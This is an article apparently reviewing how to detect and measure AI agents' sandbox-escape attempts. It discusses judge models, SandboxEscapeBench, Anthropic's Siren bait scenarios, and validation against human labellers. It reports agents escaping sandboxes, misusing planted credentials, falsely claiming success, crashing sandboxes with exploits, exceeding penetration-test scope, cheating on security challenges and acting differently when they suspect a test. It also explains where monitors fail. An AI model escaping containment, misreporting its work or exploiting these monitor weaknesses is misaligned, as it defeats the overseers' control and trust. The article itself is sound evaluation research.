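The experiment also shows how much a judge's flag rate can change when the agents stay the same. Mohammadi reran the reply-only judge on a newer version of the software that serves the model, and it flagged 23 of the 100 clean runs instead of 33. A smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, flagged 397 of the 400 runs. Its sensitivity of 99% is misleading on its own, because it also flagged almost all the clean runs.

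These figures come from two small models and one artificial setting, and none of the faults is an escape attempt. The step-checking judge flagged none of the 100 clean runs, but its actual false-positive rate could be as high as 3.6%, a bound far too loose for counting rare events. Mohammadi also gave every judge the written procedure, so the experiment can't show how much accuracy a judge loses when it isn't told what the agent's instructions allowed.

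### With or without the agent's reasoning

There is much less evidence about whether a judge should read the agent's reasoning. *Divergent Paths* (2026) offers some indirect support for doing so. It trains a predictor of whether an agent will complete its task. For one agent on one benchmark, a predictor that read only the reasoning scored 0.886, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, so reasoning evidently carries information about how a run is going. But this predictor isn't a judge, and it predicts task success rather than escape attempts. The study's other two agents didn't expose their reasoning. Mohammadi's survey of earlier work cites a stronger result by Baker and colleagues (2025), in which monitors that read reasoning could far outperform monitors that read only actions and outputs.

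In escape attempts, the agent's reasoning is often the only direct evidence of its purpose. In the invented run, only message 6 shows that the agent had the rule in mind. But a judge that reads the reasoning may accept a mistaken or false justification, and a model's stated reasoning may not reflect how it reached its decision. Reasoning can also lead to more false positives. An agent may consider a forbidden action and then decide against it, and a judge could label the thought as an attempt if the judge's instructions don't require an action.

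Scout can exclude the agent's reasoning with one setting, so an evaluator can run the same judge with and without it on a sample and read the transcripts where the labels differ. Without the reasoning, the judge is likely to miss attempts whose commands look ordinary. If most of the extra flags raised with the reasoning included are for ideas that the agent rejected, the judge's instructions need changing.

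### Whole transcripts or windows

A long transcript may not fit into a judge's context window, the amount of text a model can process at once. Meridian Labs' *Scanner Tools* explains that Scout splits such a transcript into segments that fill at most 80% of the window. It gives each segment to the judge separately, with the same prompt. Message numbers continue from one segment to the next, so citations still point to the right messages.

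The judge labels each segment separately, so it has the rules from the agent's opening messages only for the first segment, unless the question also includes them. Splitting can also divide the evidence for an attempt. For example, an agent might write a script in one segment and run it in the next, and each segment might look harmless on its own.

The evaluator then has to combine the segment results. Suppose a judge scores ten segments from 0 to 10, and the only attempt in the run earns one segment a 9 while the rest get 0. The maximum is 9, the mean is 0.9 and the median is 0. If the judge answers yes or no instead, a rule that flags the run on any "yes" catches the attempt, but a majority vote misses it. A majority vote makes sense for a property of the whole run, such as whether the agent was polite. Flagging on any "yes" raises the risk of a false flag with each extra segment.

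Scout can also use a model to combine the results. This model receives each segment's answer and explanation, so it can connect a script with its later use only if those include both. For runs with several agents, Scout returns a separate result for each agent's part of the run, so the user also has to decide how to combine them.

A transcript that fits into the context window may still be too long for the judge to read reliably. Dubois and colleagues note that models tend to overlook material in the middle of long inputs, and list the effect of length on judges as an open question. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested seven monitors on agent sessions of 2 to 64 turns. Two that were nearly perfect on short sessions did barely better than chance on long ones, and their short-session results did not predict the drop. The average across all seven declined smoothly, which hid the split between the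 monitors that stayed reliable and those that didn't. An evaluator therefore has to test the judge on transcripts as long as those it will label.

Reading only part of a run takes less compute but can miss most of the behaviour. Marchand and colleagues looked for refusals in their benchmark in two ways. A judge that examined only the opening messages found refusals by GPT-5.2 in 4 of 18 tasks. A text search of every message the agent wrote found refusal wording in about 46% of GPT-5.2's runs, typically later in the run. The two figures come from different methods, and one counts tasks while the other counts runs, so they aren't directly comparable, but a detector confined to the opening would have missed much of this wording. Escape attempts may also come late, after an agent has tried the permitted routes.

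A related shortcut is to stop reading at the first match. This is enough for a yes/no label, but not for counting attempts or checking whether the agent later escaped. Dubois and colleagues decided against stopping early when labelling refusals because an agent can refuse at first and comply later.

### Yes or no, or a score

A yes/no answer is easy to count and to compare with a human label, but it forces the judge to decide borderline cases, and the final rate doesn't show how many there were. Scout also accepts labels such as "yes", "no" and "unsure", and one of its examples converts these to 1, 0 and 0.5. The average of these values is hard to interpret, because a batch labelled entirely "unsure" gets the same average as one labelled half "yes" and half "no".

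A graded score lets the evaluator choose the threshold afterwards, but it must measure only one thing. If the instructions ask for "escape risk from 0 to 10", the judge may give 5 to both a certain but trivial attempt and a serious but uncertain one. Dubois and colleagues advise defining every point on the scale. They also report that judges' scores tend to cluster at a few values, and that judges may be more reliable on yes/no questions than on counts, though they call this anecdotal. A judge's stated confidence isn't a safe substitute for a score. Mohammadi's judge labelled one of the runs with an invented promise clean, with a confidence of 0.92.

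More detailed categories introduce additional errors. Mohammadi's step-checking judge detected 257 of the 300 faults but named the wrong type for 74 of them. An escape judge that must choose between "looking", "trying" and "getting out" could likewise find suspicious runs well but sort them poorly, so the evaluator should measure detection and sorting separately.

A judge sometimes returns no label because the model refuses to analyse material that resembles an attack. By default, Scout retries up to three times when a content filter blocks the answer. In the benchmark by Marchand and colleagues, refusals clustered on tasks with exploits that the judge treated as harmful, and on transcripts in which the agent had used the language of safety policies. Recording these missing labels as "no attempt" would lower the measured rate of attempts most for the runs most likely to contain one. Marchand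 and colleagues show them as a separate category. Their paper gives the judge as Claude Opus 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 in different places, which makes the labels harder to reproduce.

### Why repeated judgements can agree and still be wrong

Model output varies from one sample to the next, so an obvious way to improve a judge is to run it several times and take the majority label. This helps only with errors that vary between samples. Suppose a judge is wrong 10% of the time. If each transcript has its own 10% chance of an error on every pass, a majority of three passes is wrong only 2.8% of the time:

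$$3 \times 0.1^2 \times 0.9 + 0.1^3 = 0.028.$$

If the judge is instead always wrong about the same 10% of transcripts and always right about the rest, the majority vote is still wrong 10% of the time. The three passes agree on every transcript, so an evaluator who treated agreement as a sign of accuracy would miss these errors.

An escape judge probably repeats many of its errors across passes, because each pass starts from the same model, instructions and transcript. If the prompt omits the rule about package downloads, every pass lacks it. Running the judge again also won't reveal what a script did if the transcript doesn't show it. Setting the model to give the same answer every time makes the labels reproducible but doesn't fix these errors.

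Mohammadi tested majority voting with three samples from the 14-billion-parameter model. Voting took about three times as long per run and brought no measurable gain. It missed 42 of the 50 cases of invented promises, and in 32 of those none of the three samples flagged the run. Flagging a run if any sample flagged it would have raised sensitivity on this fault from 16% to 36%. It would also have lowered precision from 82% to 70% if 5% of runs were faulty, and escape attempts may be much rarer than that.

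### Panels of different models

Using several different models should help more, since they don't share all their weaknesses. How much it helps depends on how often they make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, use a standard formula for the number of independent judges that a panel is worth. With $n$ judges whose errors have an average correlation of $\bar{\rho}$,

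$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar{\rho}}.$$

A panel of ten judges, built from five open-weight models with two prompts each, chose the better of two answers where the correct choice was known. The average correlation between judges was 0.21, so their ten votes contain about as much information as votes from 3.5 independent judges. This figure doesn't predict how accurate a majority vote will be.

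Better models shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Using different providers didn't help much, because frontier models' errors were about as correlated across providers as within one. Adding five weaker open-weight judges to six frontier judges doubled the effective number of independent judges, from 1.9 to 3.8. However, the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier models.

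*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reports a similar pattern on a different task. Nine models from seven families had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct label. The panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When the panel was unanimous, it was right 90.9% of the time, while independent judges of the same quality would be expected to be right 99.99% of the time. The panel's overall accuracy was 72.0%, compared with 71.8% for the best single model.

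Neither study used agent transcripts, so the correlations for escape judges could be higher or lower. They are unlikely to be zero, because every judge on a panel normally reads the same transcript with the same gaps. Disagreement within a panel still helps identify ambiguous runs, which Dubois and colleagues suggest sending to a person. They also suggest comparing judges with other kinds of detector, such as keyword searches and rules. In the invented run, a network proxy's log could show whether the agent contacted servers that never appeared in the transcript, which extra judges reading that transcript could not detect.

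## Experiments in which the environment reveals the right answer

Mohammadi could score his judges without human reviewers because he had planted the faults himself. Evaluators can do something similar for escapes by putting a file, a password or a string of text outside the sandbox, where the agent can reach it only by crossing the boundary. If the agent returns the contents, evaluators know it escaped without having to interpret a transcript.

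### What a planted secret can prove

An evaluator can write a long random string (called a flag in security competitions) to a file on the host, start the agent in a container, and check whether the agent submits that string. An agent that stayed inside the container has practically no chance of guessing it, so a match is very strong evidence of an escape, provided that no copy exists inside the container. The string should also be new for each run, because a reused string could enter the training data of a later model, which could then submit it from memory.

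A run without a match is harder to interpret, because a failed attempt scores the same as no attempt, and so does an escape in which the agent never looked at the file. Let $a$ be the share of runs with a serious attempt and $q$ the share of those attempts that end with the flag. Then

$$\text{flag rate} = a \times q.$$

A flag rate of 40% could equally come from a model that always tries and succeeds 40% of the time, or from one that tries in 40% of runs and always succeeds. As a detector of attempts, the flag has a false-positive rate close to zero, but its sensitivity is $q$, the probability that an attempt succeeds. Because $q$ rises as models become better at exploiting weaknesses, the flag rate can go up from one model to the next even if both try equally often.

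Evaluators can choose which of the two quantities to measure. SandboxEscapeBench, the container benchmark by Marchand and colleagues, tells every agent to escape, so $a$ should be close to 1 and the flag rate mostly measures ability. Anthropic's Siren test gives agents routine work in sandboxes with weaknesses that are easy to find. This raises $q$ towards 1, so the result depends more on whether the agent chooses to escape.

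Benchmarks also differ in what counts as proof of an escape. In SandboxEscapeBench, reading a file on the host is enough. SandboxBench requires both the path and the content of a marker to match, and doesn't count read-only access to the host. Meeting the stricter criterion is better evidence that an agent gained some control of the host, but this criterion excludes escapes that would be enough to steal a password.

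### Eighteen ways out of a container

SandboxEscapeBench, which AISI and the University of Oxford released in March 2026, has 18 tasks, each built around a known weakness. Four involve the software that manages groups of containers, eight the container software and its settings, and six the host's kernel. Each container runs inside a virtual machine, and the flag is a file on that machine. An agent that breaks out of the container is still inside a second sandbox, which has no known weaknesses.

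The instructions allow the agent to do anything necessary to get the flag. An agent in this benchmark tries to leave but doesn't break a stated boundary, judged by the same two questions as the invented run above.

Marchand and colleagues first checked that each task was solvable by giving the model a working solution and confirming that it could retrieve the flag. Without this check, a task that every model failed might have been broken. They then ran each model five times on each task, with a budget of 2.5 million tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) per run.

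In two of the four unintended routes found during development, the agent logged in to the virtual machine over the network with default credentials. In the other two, it exploited a different kernel flaw from the one the task was about. The flag was genuine each time because the agent had reached the host, but it didn't prove that the agent had used the weakness under test. The team noticed these routes because they led to the flag, and then closed them. If an agent found another way out but never opened the right file, the benchmark would record a failure, and the team would miss the escape when reviewing successful ones.

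### What happened in the failed runs

Marchand and colleagues applied two kinds of classifier to the transcripts. Classifiers based on metadata, such as message counts and token use, covered all 803 transcripts from the original models. A Claude Opus 4.6 judge read about a fifth of them, one for each combination of model and task.

They defined disengagement as ceasing to call tools before the token budget ran out. A false success claim is a failed run in which the agent said it had solved the task. For four of the models, the results were:

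| Model | Runs that returned the flag | Failed runs in which the agent disengaged | Failed runs with a false success claim |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 49% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 27% | 92.3% | 30.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18% | 0% | 7.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 16% | 80.0% | 66.7% |

GPT-5.2 returned the flag more often than Claude Haiku 4.5, but it gave up in nearly all of its failed runs, while Haiku kept going until it ran out of tokens. Ranking these models by flag rate would therefore give the wrong order for how persistently they try to escape.

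The same problem affects one of the paper's own comparisons. GPT-5.2 succeeded in 27% of runs, compared with 50% for the older GPT-5. Marchand and colleagues suggest that a change in training may have weakened GPT-5.2's skills as an agent, though they can't check this. Its refusals and early exits suggest that GPT-5.2 may have been less willing to continue, and the flag rate alone can't show which explanation is right.

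Disengagement is only a rough proxy for not trying. An agent can make several serious attempts before it stops, and an agent that uses up its budget might spend most of it repeating a useless command. The measure is easy to apply to every transcript because it requires no judgement about what the agent was doing, but that also means it can't identify an attempt.

An exact comparison with the flag rejects every false claim of success. DeepSeek-R1 claimed success in 86.7% of its failed runs. It submitted an average of 21 wrong flags per run, and 94 in the worst case. A judge that relied on the agent's final message would have recorded many escapes that never happened.

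The percentages for false claims are less precise than they look. GPT-5.2's 30.8% is 4 out of 13, and Haiku's 7.1% is 1 out of 14. Those totals of 13 and 14 are about how many failures one would expect if the figures came from the judge's sample. The 95% confidence interval for 4 out of 13 is 13% to 58%. The large difference between DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Opus 4.5 is probably real, but the smaller differences may not be.

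A rule could instead count every wrong submission as a false claim of success. This would cover every run, but it would mislabel some refusals as lies or mistakes, because several GPT models used the submission tool to refuse the task or to say that it was unsolvable.

### Crashes that count as failures

The clearest escape attempts that the flag missed came from newer models. Marchand and colleagues tested four of them with a budget of 100 million tokens per run and searched every failed run for signs that the sandbox had stopped responding. They found them in all 14 of Claude Mythos Preview's failures, 19 of GPT-5.4 Pro's 30, and 15 of GPT-5.5's 32. The agents had broken their own sandboxes while running destructive exploits, usually early in the run.

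Marchand and colleagues count these runs as failures, arguing that a crash in a real deployment would attract attention and leave the agent unable to act. That makes sense for a measure of successful escapes, but the same runs are among the strongest positives in the data for a measure of attempts. A fixed search for signs of a crash found them without a judge. It would be less reliable in ordinary work, where a sandbox can also crash because a program runs out of memory.

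Success rates also rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of tokens, so an agent with a large token budget might exploit a weakness that no agent exploited with a small one. In a separate test, Marchand and colleagues told GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 which weakness was present. With fewer than 100,000 tokens, both models did far better with the hint than without it. Much of the early difficulty evidently lies in finding the weakness, so an agent staying inside a sandbox whose flaw is hard to find is poor evidence that it wouldn't leave if it could.

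### Siren

Siren largely removes this difficulty. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O’Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes an evaluation that gives models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, with something outside the sandbox that would help them finish. Anthropic published the evaluation on 24 November 2026 and now runs it on new Claude models before deployment.

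According to Infobae's *Anthropic puso trampas a sus agentes de IA para ver si escapan* (2026), Siren has more than 1,700 scenarios built from 26 sandboxes, which range from light isolation to full virtual machines. Each sandbox has a misconfiguration or a publicly known vulnerability that Anthropic chose because it was easy to find. The agent receives an ordinary system-administration task, which in some scenarios can't be finished from inside the sandbox. The bait is an important file, a credential or a service that imitates the internet. As in SandboxEscapeBench, a second sandbox surrounds the first, so an agent that gets out can't do real damage.

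The scenarios also contain text meant to tempt the agent, such as requests for a thorough search or emphasis on stakes and urgency, but this text must not give permission to leave. Anthropic used Claude to write and test these texts, and AI judges discarded the ones that were unrealistic or that authorised an exit. If the judges missed a text that implied permission, an agent's exit would look like a violation even though the text allowed it. The right answer in Siren therefore depends partly on interpretation, unlike the random string in a flag test.

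### Three labels, with different evidence behind them

Siren measures whether the agent reached outside the sandbox, whether it used the bait, and whether that use was misaligned. The label for reaching outside is broad. In Anthropic's announcement, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026), it covers models that "accessed, tried to access, or looked outside the sandbox". It therefore includes failed attempts, which a flag would miss, and some behaviour that many people would call exploration.

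Misaligned use means that the agent used the bait in a way that no reasonable reading of the scenario allows. In a typical case described in Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe*, the agent reads a credential left outside the sandbox and runs a command with it, convinced that its task permits this. This still counts as misaligned use, but a judge asked whether the agent *knowingly* crossed a boundary might label the run as clean.

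The environment can supply more of the evidence for some labels than for others. If a planted credential has a unique value, a login with that value proves that the agent used it, much as a retrieved flag proves that the agent reached it. A record of file access or network connections can show that an agent tried to access something outside, but someone still has to decide whether listing a folder counts as looking. For misaligned use, the labeller has to judge whether a reasonable reading of the task, the tempting text and any permissions in the prompt allows the action, which files on the host can't show.

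The four most recent models tested, Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and Mythos 5.2, reached outside in 21% to 32% of scenarios and put the bait to misaligned use in 0.6% to 1.6%. Only about 2% to 8% of the scenarios in which one of these four models reached outside ended in misaligned use, depending on which model each figure belongs to. Some press accounts merge the two categories despite this large difference. The rate of misaligned use was higher for the older models, at 12.7% of scenarios for Mythos 5.1 and 25.8% for Mythos 5.

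### How precise the Siren rates are

If each model ran each scenario once, 0.6% to 1.6% of 1,700 is about 10 to 27 cases per model. If a labeller judged every run and mislabelled 1% of harmless ones as misaligned, it would produce about 17 false cases for a recent model, enough to account for most of that model's rate. The same error rate would hardly affect the result for Mythos 5, which had about 440 cases.

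The bait reduces this risk. A run in which the agent never used the bait can't contain misaligned use of it, so the labeller needs to judge only the runs with confirmed use. If there were 100 such runs, the same error rate would produce at most one false case. This is an advantage over asking a judge to look for any misalignment in 1,700 transcripts. The remaining error depends on how accurately the labeller judges the runs with confirmed use, and Clubic's account includes no error rates for that step.

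Sampling error is also larger than the number of scenarios suggests, because 1,700 scenarios from 26 sandboxes means about 65 that share each sandbox. An agent that notices the flaw in one of them will probably notice it in many of the others. The formula for panels of correlated judges has a close relative for this situation. With $n$ scenarios in groups of $m$ and an average correlation of $\rho$ within a group,

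$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}.$$

Even an illustrative correlation of 0.05 would reduce 1,700 scenarios to the equivalent of about 405 independent ones. A measured rate of 0.6% would then be compatible with true rates from 0.2% to 2%, and a measured 1.6% with rates from 0.8% to 3.4%. These ranges overlap, so ranking the recent models by their misaligned-use rates would be unwise. The fall from 12.7% or 25.8% is much too large for this uncertainty to explain.

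Infobae reports that Anthropic attributes part of that fall to training that discourages models from crossing boundaries, but that this training isn't enough to explain Mythos 5.2's result.

### How much the prompt changes the rate

How often a model reaches outside its sandbox can depend heavily on its instructions. Anthropic added a description of the sandbox and six rules to the system message, including bans on reading the host's files outside the workspace and on using credentials unrelated to the task. The rules also required the agent to stop and report when it needed access it didn't have. With these additions, models reached outside 68% to 96% less often. The recent models still did so in about 2% of scenarios or fewer, and Mythos 5 did in almost a quarter.

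Much of the original 21% to 32% therefore came from agents that stayed within the boundary once someone told them where it was. Their earlier actions count as escape attempts only if the definition does not require a stated rule. The remaining cases are fewer but more serious, because those agents had been explicitly told not to cross the boundary.

According to HeadTopics' *Anthropicが「わざとセキュリティの甘いサンドボックスにAIを配置して行動を観察する」というセキュリティ評価手法「Siren」について解説*, a Japanese news summary, Anthropic also tested versions of the scenarios that removed the deadlines and stated costs, the wording about searching and permissions, or all of the tempting text. The wording about searching and permissions may have led agents to reach outside the sandbox. An agent could easily mistake an instruction to search everywhere for permission to leave, which makes the broad label a doubtful measure of misbehaviour.

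### Replaying misuse cases through auto mode

Runs with known outcomes can also be used to test another detector. Auto mode, a feature of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, sends each action to a classifier that checks whether the action fits the user's request. Anthropic replayed commands from the Siren runs that ended in misaligned use through this classifier. Clubic reports that the classifier blocked the first command aimed at the bait in 96% to 100% of cases.

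Blocking the first such command is a demanding criterion, because a detector that reacted only after the agent had used the credential would fail it. But Anthropic had tuned the classifier on these same runs, so the result is probably too favourable, as the researchers acknowledge. A fairer test would tune it on runs from, say, 20 of the sandboxes and test it on the other six. The replay also covered only shell commands, so it doesn't measure the classifier's sensitivity to misuse through other tools.

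The small number of cases is another reason for caution. If a recent model produced ten cases of misaligned use and the classifier blocked all ten, its true sensitivity for that model could still be as low as 74%, at 95% confidence. The estimate for Mythos 5 is much more precise because that model produced so many cases. Detectors may therefore be hardest to test on the models that companies want to deploy, since those models produce few cases.

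A replay of only misuse cases can't provide a false-positive rate, so measuring auto mode's errors in ordinary use requires separate data. A replay also stops being realistic at the first block, because the original agent was never blocked. If it had been, it might have given up, asked for help or tried something else.

Anthropic ran new tests with auto mode, the written rules and tools for reporting flaws all in place. Misaligned use fell to 0% for five models and to 0.1% for Mythos 5. Finding no cases in 1,700 independent scenarios would put the true rate in such scenarios below about 0.18%, but these scenarios shared sandboxes, so the bound is looser. Two of the models also completed about nine percentage points fewer of the tasks they could have finished without leaving the sandbox. This suggests the measures interfered with legitimate work, although the combined figure doesn't show how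 much of the loss was due to the classifier.

### From a planted temptation to ordinary work

Anthropic cautions that Siren's rates don't estimate how often its models misbehave in real use. A natural rate depends on how often each kind of situation arises as well as on what the agent does in it:

$$\text{natural rate} = \sum_k P(\text{situation } k) \times P(\text{misuse} \mid \text{situation } k).$$

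Siren estimates the last term for deliberately tempting situations. Suppose one ordinary run in 10,000 combines a weak sandbox, useful material outside it and pressure to finish. A misuse rate of 1.6% in those runs would add 1.6 cases per million ordinary runs to the total. Nobody has published the real frequency of such situations, and other situations would add more cases. So Siren is better suited to comparing models, or the same model under different instructions, than to predicting how many incidents a company will have.

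Planted bait also detects only the behaviour that its designers prepared for. An agent could leave by an unexpected route and do something harmful without touching the bait, and a label based on use of the bait would miss it. The real incidents of 2026 revealed a similar gap in Anthropic's testing. Anthropic acknowledges that its audits before release didn't find misalignment as severe as those incidents revealed. It has since added tests aimed at this behaviour, including a misconfigured security exercise that has no solution within the permitted scope.

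Models may also behave differently because they suspect a test. The experiment in which an agent identified AISI from inside its sandbox shows that the surroundings can reveal the evaluator. A scenario with an obvious flaw and a convenient password may also look suspicious by itself. In Siren, the four recent models mentioned the possibility of a test in 43% to 67% of scenarios, compared with 29% and 36% for the two older ones. The models that misbehaved least were also the most suspicious. Anthropic says it can't tell whether suspicion made them more careful or whether training produced both traits.

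The misuse rates limit how much the voiced suspicion can explain. Among the recent models, the highest misuse rate is 1.6% and the highest rate of voiced suspicion is 67%. If all the misuse by a model with both rates occurred in the 33% of scenarios where it voiced no suspicion, its misuse rate in those scenarios would be 4.8%, well below Mythos 5.1's overall 12.7%. Suspicion could still have an effect, because a model may suspect a test without mentioning it, and the scenarios that arouse no suspicion may differ in other ways.

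It is also uncertain whether suspicion makes a model more careful. In the Russian news report *Anthropic создала ловушку для ИИ-моделей и проверила, будут ли те нарушать запреты* (2026), O'Rahilly says other Anthropic experiments unexpectedly found that Claude may respect limits better when it believes a situation is real. If that holds for Siren, the measured rates would be higher than the rates for the same scenarios in real work. If suspicion instead restrains the models, the measured rates would be lower.

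## How well automated labels agree with human labels

Most runs contain no planted secret, so evaluators have to establish the ground truth by asking people to read and label a sample of transcripts. They then compare these labels with the detector's. No published study appears to do this for a judge of escape attempts. Marchand and colleagues had three security experts rate the difficulty of their 18 container escapes and measured how closely the experts agreed, but they don't compare their judge's labels with human ones. Anthropic gives no error rates for its real-time escape classifier. The closest evidence comes from judges that look for related behaviour, such as breaking the rules of a security test.

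### Building a validation set

Human labellers need enough system administration experience to tell an escape attempt from ordinary debugging. At least two should label each run, working separately and without knowing the detector's decision, because someone who knows that a judge flagged a run may look harder for a reason to agree. They should see everything the judge sees, including the sandbox's rules, and preferably more. If they read only the transcript, they will miss a connection that appears only in the network log, and the judge's failure to flag it will count as a correct label.

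Human labellers will disagree about some runs. A majority vote settles disagreements quickly but gives a 3–2 split the same label as a unanimous decision. Discussion can correct an oversight, such as a command that one person missed in a long transcript, but the most confident person may win the argument. In either case, the evaluator should keep the original labels because they show how often people disagree. If the disagreements reveal an unclear definition, the evaluator has to rewrite it and test the judge on new runs. The final test should also exclude runs used to improve the judge's prompt.

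If people label only the flagged runs, they can measure precision but not sensitivity, because the misses are among the unflagged runs. Marchand and colleagues checked their text search for refusals by inspecting the passages it matched, and found that the great majority were real refusals. That is good evidence of precision, but it doesn't show how many refusals the search missed because they were worded differently.

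A random sample of the unflagged runs can reveal such misses, but it has to be large. The detector in the first worked example caught 90 of 100 attempts and left 98,911 runs unflagged. If reviewers read all the flagged runs and a random 2,000 of the unflagged ones, and found no attempts among the 2,000, up to 0.15% of the unflagged runs (about 148) could still contain an attempt, at 95% confidence. The evaluator could then conclude only that the detector's sensitivity is at least 38%.

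Evaluators can sample more efficiently by reading a larger share of the runs that look suspicious, for example because a broad rule matched them, and then weighting the results to correct for the imbalance. If reviewers read one in ten of the suspicious runs and one in 1,000 of the rest, each attempt they find counts as ten in the first group and as 1,000 in the second. Without this weighting, evaluators will overestimate both the base rate and the judge's precision.

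### Agreement when attempts are rare

The simplest comparison is raw agreement, the share of runs to which the human and the judge give the same label. Suppose they both label 1,000 transcripts. Each finds 20 escape attempts, but only ten of these are the same:

| | Judge: attempt | Judge: no attempt | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Human: attempt | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Human: no attempt | 10 | 970 | 980 |
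| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The judge and the human agree on 980 of 1,000 transcripts, or 98%, even though the judge misses half of the attempts that the human found. A judge that labelled every transcript "no attempt" would also agree with the human on 98% of them.

Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for the agreement that two labellers would reach by chance. With observed agreement $p_o$ and chance agreement $p_e$,

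$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In the example, the human and the judge each label 2% of transcripts positive. If they did so at random, they would agree on

$$p_e = 0.02 \times 0.02 + 0.98 \times 0.98 = 0.9608,$$

which gives

$$\kappa = \frac{0.98 - 0.9608}{1 - 0.9608} \approx 0.49.$$

The judge that never flags anything gets a kappa of 0.

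Kappa combines misses and false flags into one number, but correcting an attempt rate requires each separately. Kappa also changes with the base rate. Taking the human labels as correct, the judge in the example has a sensitivity of 50% and a false-positive rate of about 1%. If only one transcript in 1,000 contained an attempt and these error rates stayed the same, raw agreement would rise to 98.9% and kappa would fall to 0.08. Kappa measured on a collection with many attempts is therefore a poor guide to agreement on one with few, and it is better to publish the whole table. Even then, the sensitivity estimate is imprecise with only 20 positives. The judge caught ten of them, which gives a 95% interval of about 30% to 70%.

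### Scope violations in penetration tests

The most thorough comparison with human labels covers penetration tests, in which a client authorises an attack on its own systems and sets limits on it. *ScopeJudge* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges could recognise tool calls that exceeded those limits, using 100 runs by agents built on five models. Each task tempted the agents to exceed the limits because the most direct solution was outside them.

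Five professional penetration testers, who all co-wrote the paper, independently labelled each of the 4,897 tool calls. They saw a general policy, the client's request and the transcript up to that call, including earlier outputs and the agent's reasoning. The majority label became the ground truth, and 7.7% of the calls were violations. Caldwell and colleagues added no extra violations to the sample, because a higher base rate would have made the judges' precision look better. But the tasks were designed to provoke violations, so the rate in ordinary work is probably much lower.

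The testers often disagreed. Their overall agreement was 0.64 on a version of kappa for more than two labellers, and agreement between individual pairs ranged from 0.50 to 0.76. They were unanimous on 88.1% of calls, but disagreed on about 580, and there were only about 380 violations in total. Even if every violation was contested, at least one tester voted against around 200 calls that were ultimately labelled in scope.

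Caldwell and colleagues then ran eight judge models, varying how much each one saw. Some of the results were:

| Judge | What it saw besides the policy and the call | Sensitivity | Precision | False-positive rate | Calls flagged |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GLM-5.2 | Request and whole transcript so far | 86% | 53% | 6% | 12.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Request | 94% | 39% | 13% | 18.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Request | 81% | 42% | 9% | 14.7% |
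| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Request and whole transcript so far | 44% | 58% | 3% | 5.7% |

(The false-positive rates follow from the other columns and the 7.7% base rate.)

If an evaluator reported the share of flagged calls as the violation rate, the rate would be 12.6% with GLM-5.2 as the judge and 5.7% with Claude Sonnet 4.6, although both read the same transcripts. The testers' own figure lies between the two. Giving Sonnet the transcript cut its sensitivity almost in half, as its two rows show, so validating a model in one set-up does not validate it in others. Seven of the eight judges caught almost no violations when they were not given the client's request, which set the limits.

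Even the best of these judges would be a poor detector of rare events. If one call in 1,000 were a violation and GLM-5.2's error rates stayed the same, only about 1.3% of its flags would be correct. If its errors were also independent, more than 90% of 39-call runs (about the median length here) with no violations would contain at least one false flag.

GLM-5.2 had the best F1, which combines precision $P$ and sensitivity $S$ as $2PS/(P+S)$. It scored 0.66, while the average tester scored 0.78 against the majority of the other four. Caldwell and colleagues argue that nobody should expect a judge to agree with the consensus more often than the experts agree with one another. That makes 0.78 a useful reference, but a good judge could score higher because a majority vote cancels out some individual mistakes. One of the testers reached 0.89.

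The study covers one kind of work, and each judge labelled each call only once per set-up, so small differences between judges mean little. The behaviour the judges labelled also differs from an escape attempt. In one example, the client has limited an agent to reading support tickets on a practice website, and the agent proposes to reassign a ticket to itself. This breaks the client's rules, but the agent isn't trying to reach anything outside its sandbox. An escape judge would have to separate such calls from attempts to leave the sandbox, and none of the published error rates measure how well a judge can do that.

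### Cheating on security challenges

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by a team that included two of the *ScopeJudge* researchers, used a judge to count cheating. The team gave 22 models 23 challenges from Cybench, a benchmark of security-competition problems, under three sets of instructions. They counted it as cheating when a model searched the web for a published solution, or looked through the sandbox for the answer or the evaluator's files.

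Labelling the 1,518 transcripts took four stages. A Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge read each transcript, and then a set of rules searched it for known signs of cheating. Where the two disagreed, the judge re-examined the action. A human reviewer settled the remaining cases and checked flagged actions and verdicts in which the judge had only medium confidence.

This procedure is a reasonable way to remove false positives, because humans review the flagged and doubtful cases. But transcripts that both the judge and the rules found clean were labelled clean without human review, so the amount of cheating that both missed is unknown. The paper also doesn't report how often human reviewers agreed with each other.

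Kouremetis and colleagues didn't validate the judge separately and relied on the performance figures from *ScopeJudge*. In that study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught only 44% of scope violations when it could see the whole transcript. The new judge had a different question and prompt, so its sensitivity to cheating might be much higher, but the earlier study is no evidence that it is. When Kouremetis and colleagues read several hundred transcripts by hand, they found that the judge missed more in transcripts of over 100 messages, and the average transcript in their data had about 111. They added the rules to catch what the judge missed.

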